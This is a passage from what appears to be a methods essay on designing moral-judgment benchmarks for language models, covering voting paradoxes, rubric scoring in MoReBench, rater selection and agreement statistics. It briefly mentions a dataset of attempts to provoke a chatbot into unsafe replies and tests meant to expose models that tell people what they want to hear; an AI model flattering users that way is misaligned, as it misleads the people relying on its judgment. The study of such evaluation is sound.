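Changing the voting rule doesn't solve the problem in general. Christian List and Philip Pettit proved in 2002 that for linked questions like these, no method can guarantee a consistent result if it accepts any consistent set of opinions from each person, treats everyone alike and applies the same rule to every question. Researchers can get consistency by giving up one of these conditions. For example, they can give up the same-rule condition by deriving the verdict from the votes on the reasons.

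Snoswell and colleagues cite this result to support their claim that combined judgments will probably be inconsistent. The theorem shows that inconsistency can happen, but how often it happens depends on how opinions are spread. A rater can answer the three questions consistently in four ways. If three raters each picked one of these at random, the majority would contradict itself in 6 of the 64 possible combinations, or about 9 percent. With very large panels, the figure would approach 25 percent. Real opinions aren't random, so neither number is a forecast. Most benchmark builders would never notice the problem, because they ask for one verdict per case and omit the linked questions that would expose it.

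### What defenders of a ground truth can reply

A question can have a right answer even when people disagree about it. Two doctors can disagree about which of two diseases a patient has when only one diagnosis is correct, and a moral realist can say the same about item 3. Realists can also treat the votes as evidence. The Marquis de Condorcet argued in 1785 that if voters are each more likely to be right than wrong, and make their mistakes independently, a majority is more reliable than a single voter. Suppose each of the ten raters has a 70 percent chance of being right about any case, and that both verdicts are equally likely beforehand. The six-to-four vote on item 3 would then give "acceptable" an 84 percent chance of being right, and the nine-to-one vote on item 4 would make "unacceptable" almost certain.

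Researchers can't check the 70 percent figure without already knowing the right answers. If the raters were right only 55 percent of the time, the vote on item 3 would give "acceptable" a 60 percent chance of being correct, and if they were usually wrong, the vote would be evidence against "acceptable". Raters who grew up with similar ideas about family are also unlikely to make independent mistakes. So the reply shows that disagreement is compatible with moral truth, but it doesn't give a designer a trustworthy answer key for item 3.

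A defender has a stronger case when nearly everyone agrees on the answer. Even the critics concede much of this. Snoswell and colleagues reject ground truth "outside of extreme cases", and LaCroix and Luccioni accept that rival moral theories often recommend the same action. Someone who thinks morality is about consequences and someone who thinks it is about duties would both tell the man in item 4 to return the cash. Near-unanimity doesn't prove an answer right, as the example of the abolitionists shows, but the key for item 4 doesn't depend on choosing between these theories. The practical dispute is therefore mostly about cases like item 3.

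For those cases, Snoswell and colleagues would replace correctness with reasonableness. They want a model to reach verdicts within an acceptable range, justify them with adequate reasons, treat similar cases consistently, and make only reasonable mistakes. They argue that people in a pluralistic society expect roughly this of one another because it lets them cooperate without first agreeing about morality. Lazar, in *Are Frontier Models Good at Ethics?*, defines a reasonable response more briefly as one that is well reasoned and falls within a socially acceptable range.

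This improves the scoring of the four dilemmas. Suppose a verdict counts as reasonable if at least 20 percent of the panel gave it. Both answers are then right on items 2 and 3, while items 1 and 4 still have one right answer each. Models M and N, which differ only on item 3, now both score 100 percent. A model that calls everything acceptable still gets 75 percent, so it no longer ties with N.

But "reasonable" needs a standard as much as "correct" does. If the threshold were 10 percent, keeping the cash would become a reasonable view, and the model that approves of everything would score 100. If it were 30 percent, the two raters who objected to the white lie about the sweater would be unreasonable. The designer can't work out from the votes where to put the line. A headcount may also be the wrong kind of standard, since a popular view can be a prejudice even when a rare one has excellent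 arguments behind it. Zhu and Lazar (2026), in *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?*, acknowledge that setting the standard of reasonableness needs more philosophical work. The approach still has an advantage, because people who disagree about item 3 may agree that both answers to it are reasonable. This is easier to get than agreement on the verdict, but a designer would have to check for it, for example by asking raters which opposing answers they could respect.

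### Performance and competence

A model can also give a reasonable verdict for no good reason. Haas, Bridgers and colleagues address this in *A Roadmap for Evaluating Moral Competence in Large Language Models* (*Nature*, February 2026). According to UAB Reporter (2026), the news site of co-author Joshua May's university, they distinguish moral performance, producing morally appropriate outputs, from moral competence, producing them on the basis of morally relevant considerations. This definition of competence concerns what an answer is based on, whereas Kilov and colleagues defined it by how an agent acts. Haas and colleagues argue that competence is likely to be the best evidence that a model will keep performing well at scale.

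They argue that existing tests can't establish competence, partly because models have probably seen the standard moral questions and the commentary on them during training. They propose writing new questions to expose models that guess what people want to hear, and varying the details of each case. For example, lying to a spouse is usually wrong but may be fine when it protects a surprise party, so a competent model should take the party into account but give the same answer whatever the day of the week.

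Testing whether a model's verdicts change with relevant details and not with irrelevant ones is promising for contested cases because it doesn't require an agreed answer. If a woman reports her brother for fraud, one model could approve and another disapprove, and both could pass if their verdicts depended on the size of the fraud and not on the day of the week. But people also disagree about which details are relevant. If researchers replaced the brother with a stranger, a rater who values family loyalty would expect a competent model to become more willing to approve of the report, while a rater who thinks the law applies equally to everyone might count that shift as a fault. The test works well when people agree on whether a detail is relevant, but otherwise there is again no agreed answer to score against.

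Haas and colleagues accept that no clever test will solve the problem of pluralism, by which they mean that morality varies substantially between cultures and areas of life. They suggest that developing culturally specific evaluations of moral competence may take a global initiative. Such evaluations would stop researchers from marking a model wrong in one country for following the norms of another. They would do less to address disagreement within a culture. Even if the ten raters in the example all shared a culture, a benchmark built for that culture would still need a way to handle a six-to-four split.

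### Scoring reasons instead of verdicts

*MoReBench* (2025), by Chiu, Lee, Calcott and colleagues, tries to score moral reasoning without choosing a verdict. It contains 1,000 moral dilemmas, some about advice to a person and some about what an AI system should do on its own. Fifty-three experts in moral philosophy wrote the rubrics, one for each dilemma. Each rubric lists at least 20 criteria for what good reasoning about the dilemma should include or avoid. A criterion might be that the response identifies everyone affected, explains how it weighs two conflicting duties, or avoids recommending something illegal.

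The experts gave each criterion a weight from +3 (critically important) to −3 (critically detrimental), and a second expert reviewed every rubric and could add or edit criteria. A language model then decides whether a response meets each one. A response that meets all the positive criteria and none of the negative ones scores 100, and one that does the reverse scores 0. This amounts to the share of the total weight that the response earns, ignoring plus and minus signs, with credit for each positive criterion it meets and each negative one it avoids. (The printed formula codes a miss as −1, which would make the lowest score −100, so the share is the reading that fits the description.)

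Suppose an expert wrote this much shorter rubric for item 3:

| Criterion | Weight |
|---|---|
| Notes that hidden income shifts the tax burden onto others | +3 |
| Notes that loyalty gives her a reason not to report him | +2 |
| Considers warning him first | +2 |
| Advises her to help him hide the money | −3 |

The weights add up to 10, ignoring signs. One response discusses the burden on other taxpayers and the possibility of a warning but not loyalty. It also avoids the bad advice, so it earns 3 + 2 + 3 = 8 points and scores 80. Another response discusses loyalty and the warning but not the other taxpayers, and it scores 70. Suppose a second expert, who puts family first, wrote the same four criteria but swapped the weights on taxpayers and loyalty. The scores would then be 70 and 80. Which response scores higher still depends on how the expert weighs loyalty against law, even though neither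 expert scored a verdict.

The published checks on *MoReBench* don't show how often this happens. Two experts who independently graded the same responses agreed well on whether each criterion was met, with a Cohen's kappa (a chance-corrected statistic for two raters) of 0.75. No one measured whether experts agree on what belongs in a rubric, which would require two experts to write rubrics for the same case independently. The reviewers started from a finished rubric, and people who edit a list are likely to leave most of it alone. About 83 percent of the experts also came from the United States, the United Kingdom or Canada, which is why Handoko, Siegel and Lee (2026) name cross-cultural analysis as future work in *MoReBench*, a summary published by the company Scale AI.

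Chiu and colleagues tested whether the rubrics favor one conclusion. For 30 dilemmas, each with two possible actions, one group of experts wrote high-quality arguments for a randomly assigned action, and another group wrote high-quality arguments for the opposite one. The two sets scored 0.53 and 0.55 on average, a difference that was not statistically significant. However, this comparison could hardly have detected a bias within individual dilemmas. Even if every rubric strongly favored one action, random assignment would have put each group on the favored side about half the time, and the averages would still have been nearly equal. A better test would compare the two arguments within each dilemma and report the size of the gaps, regardless of direction.

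Even these arguments, which experts wrote to be good, fell far short of full marks. A good argument usually follows one line of thought and doesn't mention everything a rubric writer might list. Zhu and Lazar make a similar point about models, whose open-ended answers scored between about 63 and 75 in their reanalysis. When they asked three leading models to write rubrics, as the experts had, the models' rubrics covered 84 to 89 percent of the human rubrics' content by weight. The models could evidently list many considerations that they had left out of their answers.

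Zhu and Lazar also found evidence that some disagreement had carried over into the rubrics. *MoReBench* instructed experts to write criteria that most good responses would meet and that were not tied to one line of argument. GPT-5.4 checked all 11,450 criteria for the 500 public dilemmas against these instructions, and Gemini 3.1 Pro reviewed its proposed changes. Together they rewrote 44 percent of the criteria. The average score of 13 models then rose from 70.9 to 89.3. GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro were among the 13, so they helped rewrite the criteria used to score them, but their scores rose by about as much as those of the other models.

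On this evidence, a large part of what looked like poor moral reasoning was a failure to say what a particular expert had in mind. This doesn't show that the models reason well, because more general criteria are easier to meet. The gap between the best and worst model shrank from 11.7 to 7.6 points, and Gemma 3 4B, a very small model, scored about 89, level with Gemini 3.1 Pro. The rewritten rubrics may be fairer to different points of view, but they are less useful for telling models apart.

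Lazar calls the *MoReBench* rubrics a "candidate for ground truth", which seems accurate. The rubrics replace an answer key of verdicts with one of weighted considerations. This is an improvement because people on both sides of item 3 can accept that a good response should mention both loyalty and tax law, though they are less likely to agree on which deserves a weight of 3.

MoReBench-Theory, a further set of 150 examples from the project, deals with this problem by fixing the standard in advance. The experts wrote each rubric from within one of five named moral theories, and the models had to reason within the same theory. Models averaged 65.9 percent on Kantian ethics, which centers on duties, and 64.8 percent on Bentham's utilitarianism, which judges acts by the happiness they produce. They did worse on Aristotle's virtue ethics, at 58.0 percent, and on Gauthier's contractarianism, which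 derives morality from bargains among self-interested people, at 56.7 percent. A utilitarian can accept the Kantian score as a measure of how well a model reasons within Kantian ethics without accepting that anyone should reason that way.

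## Choosing the cases, the raters and the form of the question

After settling on a construct, designers must choose cases, find raters and word the question. Any of these choices can unintentionally change the construct being measured. For example, a team that sets out to measure how people judge everyday dilemmas can end up measuring how five trained students apply a manual to easy dilemmas.

### Covering the domain

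The choice of cases determines content validity, the first of Messick's six aspects. *A Framework for Generating Valid Context-Specific Benchmarks through Expert Guidance* (2026) distinguishes which relevant factors the cases include from how the cases express them. The four dilemmas are weak in both respects, because they leave out work, medicine, sex and violence, and each is a single tidy sentence.

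*BenchBrowser* (2026) describes a simple check, which is to hold the ability fixed, vary one facet of it (for coding, the programming language), and count the relevant examples. In a collection of 70,000 benchmark examples, most abilities had some facets with plenty of examples and others with almost none. For moral judgment, the facet could be the relationship between the people involved or the kind of wrong. But someone has to decide which facets matter, and people who disagree about morality will disagree about this too. A designer who thinks that what consenting adults do in private raises no moral question won't notice that the benchmark lacks such cases.

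Practical rules for selecting cases also narrow the domain. *Controversy and Group Certainty Jointly Shape Everyday Moral Judgments* (2026) started with 102,998 posts from a forum about personal quarrels. It kept the 9,998 posts that had at least 50 top-level comments with a verdict. It also dropped every topic with fewer than 800 posts, including gender, breakups and drinking, and ended up with 135 situations. The comment minimum makes sense because a rating distribution needs plenty of votes, but results from these cases apply to the quarrels that this forum discusses often and at length.

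The mix of cases also affects a model's score. In the study by Machidon and colleagues, the small open model Gemma 12B matched the raters' majority on 91 percent of the commonsense items but only 50.5 percent of the utilitarian ones, which ask which of two outcomes is better. Its overall score of 78.5 percent depends on the study's use of 100 items from each of five domains. A different mix could move the same model's score close to 91 percent or down to about chance.

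### Dropping disputed items

Many builders discard items on which raters disagree, as ETHICS did. Suppose the builder of the four dilemmas keeps only items with at least 80 percent agreement. This removes item 3, the tax report, and raises the share of rater pairs who gave the same answer from 73 to 81 percent, although no rater has changed their mind. Models M and N now tie at 100 percent.

The filter removes the cases where judgment is hardest, so it suits a narrow claim, such as that a model recognizes what nearly everyone considers wrong, but not a claim about moral judgment in general.

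Russo, Röttger and colleagues (2025) kept the disputed cases in *The Pluralistic Moral Gap*. For 1,618 forum dilemmas, they compared the share of people who found an act acceptable with the share of a model's repeated answers that called it acceptable. The two shares were close when at least 90 percent of people agreed, but GPT models were off by about 34 percentage points when people split almost evenly. Some of this difference is arithmetic, because a model that always gives the majority answer can be off by at most 10 points when 90 percent agree but by nearly 50 when people are evenly split. Still, a benchmark without disputed cases would have missed this gap, and Russo and colleagues reasonably suspect that people want moral advice mostly about such cases.

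Easy cases can also make models look more alike than they are. *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?* (2026) compares five frontier models and finds high overall agreement, but easy cases account for most of it. The models disagree mainly on questions that philosophers also dispute, such as whether to torture someone to find a ticking bomb.

Some builders instead keep only controversial cases. For *Me, Myself, and π* (2026), three language models estimated how likely each of two options was to be chosen, and a dilemma was kept only if their estimates differed enough. This selects for disagreement between models, which may not match disagreement between people. If all three models estimate fifty-fifty odds, the filter discards the dilemma because their estimates are identical, even though it may be the most contested of all. A benchmark of only controversial cases also could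 not detect a model that gets uncontroversial ones wrong, for example by approving of keeping the cash from a stranger's wallet.

It seems better to keep both the items raters agreed on and the items they split on, record the level of agreement for each, and report scores separately by level. Builders can still remove items that raters flagged as unclearly worded, but they should not remove an item because the vote was close.

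### Relevant facts among irrelevant ones

Even a well-chosen case can make the task too easy. Kilov and colleagues argue that writers of short moral cases "pre-highlight" what matters by keeping only details with obvious moral weight, using loaded verbs such as "steal" or "lie", and presenting the story as a dilemma. Readers assume that whatever remains is relevant. Item 3 does all of this when it mentions a brother "hiding income". In a less helpful version, a woman is clearing out her brother's van and finds, among paint tins and a parking fine, a second invoice book with jobs that are missing from the accounts she types up for him. She calls the tax office. A model now has to work out that the invoice book matters and the parking fine probably doesn't.

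Kilov and colleagues ran two experiments to see what difference this makes. In each, six models and a group of non-experts answered questions about 12 cases. Separate assessors then compared pairs of answers and chose which was better at identifying the morally relevant features, weighing them, giving reasons, drawing conclusions and spotting missing information. The table shows the results for identifying relevant features. Positive numbers mean assessors preferred the model's answers to the non-experts'.

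| | Published cases | New cases |
|---|---|---|
| Source | Four existing datasets | Unpublished stories, with loaded language taken out and irrelevant details included |
| Assessors | 590 | 586 |
| Significantly better than non-experts | GPT-4o (0.33), o1 (0.24), DeepSeek V3 (0.17), Claude 3.7 Sonnet (0.14) | No model |
| Significantly worse than non-experts | No model | Claude 3.7 Sonnet (−0.35), Gemini 1.5 Flash (−0.21), DeepSeek V3 (−0.14) |

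The numbers are log-odds. A value of 0.33 means assessors would prefer the model's answer about 58 percent of the time, and −0.35 means about 41 percent, so these are moderate effects. On the published cases, no model did significantly worse than the non-experts on any of the five questions. On the new cases, Claude and Gemini also did worse at weighing the features, but no model differed significantly in giving reasons or drawing conclusions. Professional philosophers, who took part only in the second experiment, did no better than the non-experts.

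The irrelevant details may not be the only cause. The models may have seen the published cases in training, but they can't have seen the new ones. GPT-4o rewrote the new stories, which may have given it an advantage. The assessors also changed, from mostly North American to mostly British. The "non-expert" answers were better than average because the researchers picked the best of several human answers to each case. A cleaner test would use two versions of each new story, one with the irrelevant details and one without.

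The assessors didn't agree very well either. On average, 72 to 73 percent of them sided with the majority on a comparison, but with groups this small, random votes would give a little over 60 percent. The models also date from 2024 and early 2025, so their ranking is out of date. Even so, a benchmark of short, edited cases doesn't test whether a model can find the moral question in a messy situation, and a designer who wants to claim that it does has to keep the cases messy. Rubrics don't solve this problem. In *MoReBench*, 39 percent of the criteria reward identifying considerations, but an edited scenario may already point to them.

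### Whose judgment

A rater's vote is evidence about some group of people, and the designer has to say which group. *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks* (Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues, 2021) mentions a project in which women journalists labelled harassment aimed at women journalists. That panel fits the project's purpose but would be a poor choice for a claim about the general public. The ten raters' votes on the four dilemmas support a claim about whatever group those raters represent.

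Two large datasets show very different ways to allocate a rating budget. Both concern unsafe or offensive language rather than right and wrong in general, but a moral benchmark could copy either design.

In *DICES Dataset*, Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues (2023) describe a set of 350 conversations in which people tried to provoke a chatbot into unsafe replies. The researchers recruited 123 US raters, aiming for equal numbers in 12 groups that combined three age bands with four ethnic categories. Every rater judged every conversation, so a difference between groups can't arise because one group got worse conversations.

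The researchers then removed 19 raters for poor work, such as answering suspiciously fast or giving every conversation the same label. This is ordinary quality control, but someone who sincerely found every conversation safe would look just like someone who wasn't reading. The published counts also imply that the filter affected groups unevenly, removing 6 of 29 Black raters and none of the 22 Latine raters. Aroyo and colleagues acknowledge that separating sincere differences from error needs more work.

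Safety experts also labeled the conversations, and their label differed from the crowd's majority label on 34 percent of them. In nearly all of these disagreements, the experts had said "unsafe" and the crowd "safe". A model that reproduced the experts' labels perfectly would score about 66 percent against the crowd's majority labels.

For *D3CODE*, Davani, Díaz and colleagues (2024) recruited 4,309 raters in 21 countries, grouped into eight regions, with limits on the share of men, women and young people in each. Each rater judged the offensiveness of 40 English social media comments, and at least three people per region rated each of the 4,554 comments. DICES, with 104 raters left per conversation, can estimate how a group splits on a single case. Three raters per region are too few for that, but D3CODE can compare regions across thousands of comments. All of its raters reported reading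 English well, so those in Egypt or Brazil are probably not typical of their countries.

Designers often balance a panel by age, gender and ethnicity in the hope of capturing a range of moral views. *That is Unacceptable* (Lo, Araque and colleagues, 2025), a study of online "canceling", gives some reason to doubt that this works. In the study, 57 raters judged YouTube comments about six celebrities in trouble and filled in a questionnaire on how much they care about five moral concerns, including loyalty, authority and purity. Their questionnaire scores had no statistically significant relationship with gender, age or whether they were students, activists or researchers.

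The study included only 57 people, most of them young and all recruited in Europe, so it is weak evidence that no relationship exists. A correlation has to reach about 0.26 to be significant in a sample that size, so the study could easily have missed a modest one. One pattern in the data even suggests a relationship. When Lo and colleagues sorted the raters into two moral profiles, 11 of the 30 students but only 2 of the 17 activists had the profile that gives more weight to loyalty, authority and purity, so a panel of activists alone would have nearly left that profile out.

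Raters in the two profiles gave the comments the same average rating, 2.03 on a four-point scale of unacceptability. But those who cared more about loyalty and authority were harsher than the others on comments about Ellen DeGeneres and milder on comments about the singer Lizzo. Whether a panel's moral makeup affects the answer key may therefore depend on the cases.

Geography did matter in D3CODE, however. Davani and colleagues grouped their raters once by region and once by moral profile. Raters in six of the eight regions agreed significantly more with each other than with outsiders, as did raters in one of the six moral groups, though that group was the most distinct of all. But even within regions, chance-corrected agreement was low, between 0.09 and 0.14, so a rater's region is of little help in predicting how that person will judge a given comment.

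Demographic quotas are useful for claims about a population and may capture some moral differences, especially between regions, but they don't guarantee a morally varied panel. A designer who needs one should measure moral outlook directly, with a questionnaire of about 30 statements. Before reporting how "people" judge item 3, the designer should check whether the panel includes people who put family loyalty first.

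### Asking for a view or applying a rule

Röttger and colleagues distinguish descriptive instructions, under which raters give their own view, from prescriptive instructions, under which they apply a given rule whatever they think of it. A researcher who studies opinions needs descriptive instructions, while a company that enforces a content policy needs prescriptive ones.

To test the difference, they randomly divided 60 raters into three groups of 20 and had every rater label the same 200 Twitter posts as hateful or not.

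| Instructions | Average agreement | Fleiss' kappa |
|---|---|---|
| "Do you personally feel this post is hateful?" | 73.9% | 0.20 |
| Whether the post meets the criteria for hate speech, with detailed guidelines | 93.7% | 0.78 |
| The same question about criteria, with only a short definition | 72.5% | 0.15 |

Raters who had the official-sounding question without the guidelines agreed with each other no more than those who gave their personal view, and they tended to disagree about the same posts. The detailed guidelines produced the agreement. This was one small experiment on hate speech, but the gap in agreement is far too large to be sampling error.

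On a moral benchmark, high agreement of this kind can be mistaken for shared moral views. Suppose the guidelines for item 3 state that reporting a crime is always acceptable. All ten raters would answer "acceptable". If the guidelines instead state that nobody should expose a close relative to punishment over money, all ten would answer "unacceptable". Agreement would be perfect in both cases, even though the answer keys would be opposite and the raters' own views would still be split six to four. A model's score against either key would measure how well it applies that rule.

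Prescriptive instructions have one advantage for contested cases, which is that the rule is written down, so anyone can read it and object. Röttger and colleagues are most critical of datasets whose builders never chose between the two approaches, because their labels neither survey people's views nor apply one view consistently. Many moral benchmarks have this problem. Machidon and colleagues, for example, asked for raters' own judgments but told them to set aside law and etiquette unless directly relevant. Raters may disagree about whether the law is directly relevant to item 3.

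Agreement also depends on which attribute raters judge. Lo and colleagues asked their raters whether each YouTube comment attacked or defended the celebrity, and how unacceptable it was. Chance-corrected agreement was 0.50 on the first question and 0.22 on the second. A builder could therefore more than double the reported agreement on the same comments by asking only the first question and leaving out the moral one. Designers also choose the answer format, and can let raters mark several answers as reasonable.

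### Training raters to agree

Researchers can also raise agreement by training and selecting raters, without writing a rule for each case. *The Moral Foundations Reddit Corpus* (Trager, Ziabari and colleagues, 2022) contains 16,123 Reddit comments labeled for the moral concerns they express, such as care, loyalty or purity. Labeling these concerns is a different task from judging an act, but it also depends on the rater's moral outlook. The researchers first trained 27 undergraduates for two months. Early on, the students discussed their disagreements and sometimes changed their labels. The researchers then chose five of them to do most of the labeling, based partly on their commitment and partly on how well they agreed with the others.

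The four dilemmas show how such selection can produce unanimity. Suppose the raters who dissented on items 2 and 4 were all among the four who dissented on item 3. The other six then voted with the majority every time. A builder who keeps the five most "reliable" raters will choose them from these six and get unanimous votes on all four items. No rater has changed their mind, but the panel no longer includes those who thought the woman was wrong to report her brother.

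Trager and colleagues warn that trying to maximize agreement can inflate it artificially, and they told the students not to ignore their own beliefs to match others. Most of their kappas stayed low anyway, partly because many of the moral concerns rarely came up. The corpus therefore shows how a procedure can create agreement, but not how much it created here. Measuring that would require comparing the five students they chose with the 22 they didn't. The raters leaned liberal and came from richer families than average, which more training would not have changed.

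*The Moral Foundations Weibo Corpus* (Cao, Hu and colleagues, 2024) contains about 25,700 posts from the Chinese platform Weibo. Three trained students labeled each post, then discussed the posts they disagreed on until they reached a consensus. The reported kappas range from 0.45 for posts about people's livelihoods to 0.92 for posts about protecting animals. Any kappa calculated after such discussions partly measures how good the students were at reaching a consensus.

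There is a reasonable case, however, for letting raters discuss examples. In *Annotator in the Loop*, Schmer-Galunder, Wheelock and colleagues (2024) had small groups of raters refine definitions of qualities such as compassion and moral outrage, then meet weekly to talk through hard examples. They report higher agreement than with raters who work alone, and they consider the shared understanding better data. Some disagreement comes from misunderstanding, which discussion clears up. In their pilot studies with online workers, clearer definitions alone raised agreement from 0.09–0.25 to 0.12–0.43.

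To get the benefits of discussion without hiding its effects, a builder can record each rater's answer before and after, along with the reason for any change. Having misread the question is a good reason to correct a label, but learning that everyone else said "acceptable" is not.

### What raters write when they can

The toll-booth case, in which raters and models gave the same verdict for different reasons, was not unusual. Machidon and colleagues asked their raters to pick the moral principles behind each "morally wrong" verdict from a list of ten. Pairs of raters gave the same label 88 percent of the time across the whole benchmark. But on the commonsense items, the overlap in the principles they picked (the number both chose divided by the number either chose) averaged only 0.42 between two raters and 0.35 between raters and models.

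A fixed list still limits raters to the reasons its designers thought of. In *Just a Strange Pic*, Wang, Díaz and colleagues analyzed 5,372 optional comments from a study in which 637 people rated AI-generated images for bias, sexual content and violence. Raters wrote about fear, anger and disgust, which the form had no category for. They worried more about harm to other people than to themselves. Some objected to distorted faces, or to images that didn't match the prompt. One wrote of an image with red paint, "Scary without knowing it is paint. Most would assume blood". A harm rating alone wouldn't show that this rater was reacting to ambiguity about what the image showed.

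Wang and colleagues also used GPT-4o to count the moral concerns in the comments, but those counts are less reliable. When they tested the method on 5,000 texts from the Moral Foundations Reddit Corpus, GPT-4o found only 20 percent of the texts that human raters had labeled as about purity, and most of the texts it labeled that way were false alarms. Reading the comments is slower but, for now, probably more informative.

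The comments are also unevenly distributed, because a third of the raters never wrote one while 90 people commented on more than 20 images each. A designer who wants to know why raters split on item 3 could instead require a one-sentence reason from a random half of the panel. This would include reasons from raters who seldom comment, and comparing the two halves would show whether having to give a reason changes the verdict.

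## Measuring agreement and finding out why raters disagree

Benchmark builders usually report rater agreement as a single number. That number depends on the mix of cases as well as on the raters, and builders can't tell from a low one whether the raters were careless, confused or sincerely divided. To find out, builders need more than one round of votes and, above all, need to ask some of the same raters again.

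### Four ways to calculate agreement

Raw agreement is the share of rater pairs who gave the same answer. Ten raters make 45 pairs on each item. All 45 agree on item 1, the broken lunch date. On item 2, 29 pairs agree, 28 among the eight raters who accepted the white lie and one between the two who objected. Item 3 has 21 agreeing pairs and item 4 has 36. Across the four items, 131 of 180 pairs agree, so raw agreement is 0.728.

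Some pairs would agree even if everyone answered at random. Chance-corrected coefficients allow for that:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A negative kappa means that raters agreed less often than they would by chance. Versions of kappa differ in how they estimate chance agreement. *Multi-Label Agreement* (2026) points out that Cohen's kappa, which is for two raters, uses each rater's own answer rates. If one rater says "acceptable" 70 percent of the time and the other 50 percent, they would both say it by chance on 35 percent of items and both say "unacceptable" on 15 percent, so chance agreement is 0.50. Fleiss' kappa handles larger panels by pooling all the raters' answers. In the four dilemmas, 25 of the 40 votes were "acceptable", so chance agreement is 0.625² + 0.375² = 0.531. Observed agreement is 0.728, so kappa is (0.728 − 0.531) / (1 − 0.531)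 = 0.42.

Krippendorff's alpha starts from disagreement:

alpha = 1 − (observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance)

For yes-or-no answers, Krippendorff's alpha nearly equals Fleiss' kappa. On the four dilemmas, alpha is 1 − 0.272/0.481 = 0.43, slightly higher than kappa because it corrects for small samples. *Collect, Measure, Repeat* (Inel, Draws and Aroyo, 2023) uses alpha because it also works when some raters skipped some items and when the answers lie on a scale. On a seven-point scale, for example, alpha can treat a 6 and a 7 as a small disagreement and a 1 and a 7 as a serious one.

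For numerical ratings, many researchers prefer the intraclass correlation, the share of the variance in the ratings that comes from differences between items. In *Can Third-Party Annotators Reliably Evaluate Conversational Recommender Systems?* (2026), researchers calculate it for a single rater as

item variance / (item variance + rater variance + residual variance)

The formula includes rater variance because some people give higher ratings than others overall. A researcher who only cares whether raters put the cases in the same order can leave it out. If "acceptable" counts as 1 and "unacceptable" as 0, a simpler version that combines rater variance with the residual gives 0.50 for the four dilemmas. This value is higher than kappa only because the simpler version adjusts for the small number of items, and the gap closes as that number grows.

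### When nearly every answer is the same

Suppose two raters judge 100 cases. Both call 90 acceptable, only the first rater objects to another five, and only the second objects to the remaining five. They agree on 90 percent of the cases. But each says "acceptable" 95 percent of the time, so chance agreement is 0.95² + 0.05² = 0.905, and kappa is (0.90 − 0.905) / (1 − 0.905) = −0.05. If they had both accepted 45 cases, both rejected 45 and split on the same ten, raw agreement would still be 0.90, but kappa would be 0.80.

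This is the prevalence problem, also known as the kappa paradox, and a builder can cause it just by choosing different cases. If the builder of the four dilemmas replaces item 4, the wallet, with another case that everyone accepts, raw agreement rises from 0.73 to 0.78 but kappa falls from 0.42 to 0.13, even though the raters and their views have not changed.

Some builders respond by changing the coefficient. *DialToM* (2026), a benchmark that tests whether models can infer what people in a conversation are thinking, reports Gwet's AC1, which estimates chance agreement differently and stays high when one answer dominates. For the 100 cases it would be 0.89, which looks more reasonable than −0.05, but readers can't tell from it that the two raters never agreed that an act was wrong. That matters a great deal if the benchmark is meant to test whether models recognize wrong acts. Publishing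 the votes on every item is safer, since readers can then calculate any coefficient.

### Where the thresholds came from

A kappa of 0.42 is "moderate" on the best-known scale, which Landis and Koch proposed in 1977. Their article used two neurologists' diagnoses of multiple sclerosis as its example. They labeled 0.41 to 0.60 moderate, 0.61 to 0.80 substantial and anything higher almost perfect, but admitted that the divisions were "clearly arbitrary". Klaus Krippendorff, writing about the analysis of texts and broadcasts, set a stricter standard of 0.80, or 0.67 for tentative conclusions. Jean Carletta cited his cut-offs when she recommended kappa to computational linguists in 1996. According to Inel and colleagues, researchers now typically treat values above 0.8 as strong agreement and values close to 0.6 as acceptable.

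Neither scale was based on evidence about how much agreement a moral benchmark needs. A benchmark can also score well on either scale for the wrong reasons. If the builder of the four dilemmas drops item 3 because the vote was close, kappa rises from 0.42 to the customary minimum of 0.60, but the benchmark loses its only hard case. Written rules can also raise agreement, as they did in the hate speech experiment by Röttger and colleagues.

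Inel and colleagues warn against comparing datasets by these coefficients, because they measure how consistent raters are with one another and are weak evidence of the quality of the data. A low value can mean that the task is subjective, the guidelines are poor or the raters are unqualified. For a benchmark of contested judgment, a kappa of 0.35 may accurately reflect how people judge. If kappa were 0.85, that would be a reason to check whether the contested cases were missing.

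### What a low kappa leaves open

*Moral Safety in LLMs* has unusually helpful data on this point, because the same three people answered several questions about the same 100 dilemmas.

| Question | Fleiss' kappa | Raw agreement between pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Which option should the person follow? (before reading the consequences) | 0.32 | 65–68% |
| The same question, after reading them | 0.36 | 66–69% |
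| Does the text describe the person in good, bad or neutral terms? | 0.71 | 83–89% |
| Which option is better for that person? | 0.92 | 94–98% |

Prevalence can't explain the gap in agreement between the moral decisions and the question about who benefits. Chance agreement, calculated from the raw agreement and kappa for each pair of raters, was about 50 percent for both, so neither had a dominant answer. Missing information about the consequences doesn't seem to explain much either, because agreement barely rose once the three raters had read them.

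The three may have disagreed because they held different moral views, understood "should" differently, or found many dilemmas so close that their answers could have changed from day to day. Nobody answered the same question twice under the same conditions, so the data can't show whether a difference between two people is lasting or temporary.

### Splitting the variation into parts

Generalizability theory gives researchers a way to do this. Lee Cronbach, co-author of the 1955 paper on construct validity, later developed it with colleagues. It treats each answer as a sum:

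answer = overall average + item effect + rater effect + rater-by-item effect + momentary error

The item effect reflects how widely people accept the act. The rater effect is a person's general leniency, though *Idiosyncratic and shared contributions shape impressions from voices and faces* cautions that on a numerical scale it may only reflect how that person uses the scale. The rater-by-item effect is a lasting difference on a particular case, as when a usually lenient rater always objects to reporting a relative. Momentary error is whatever would change if the same rater judged the same case again. In *From Ground Truth to Measurement*, Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026) propose a similar division for labeled data in general.

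Here are invented variances for two large panels that judged the same cases, again with "acceptable" as 1 and "unacceptable" as 0.

| | Panel A | Panel B |
|---|---|---|
| Item | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Rater | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| Stable rater-by-item difference | 0.08 | 0.01 |
| Momentary error | 0.05 | 0.12 |
| **Total** | **0.25** | **0.25** |
| Agreement between two people | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Agreement of one person with themselves | 0.80 | 0.52 |

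Two people who judge the same case share only the item effect, so the correlation between their answers is 0.10/0.25 = 0.40 in both panels. One person who judges it twice also keeps the same leniency and the same lasting view of the case, so the correlation in Panel A rises to (0.10 + 0.02 + 0.08)/0.25 = 0.80. If half of all answers are "acceptable", two people in Panel A give the same answer 70 percent of the time, and one person repeats an answer 90 percent of the time. In Panel B, people repeat their own answers only 76 percent of the time.

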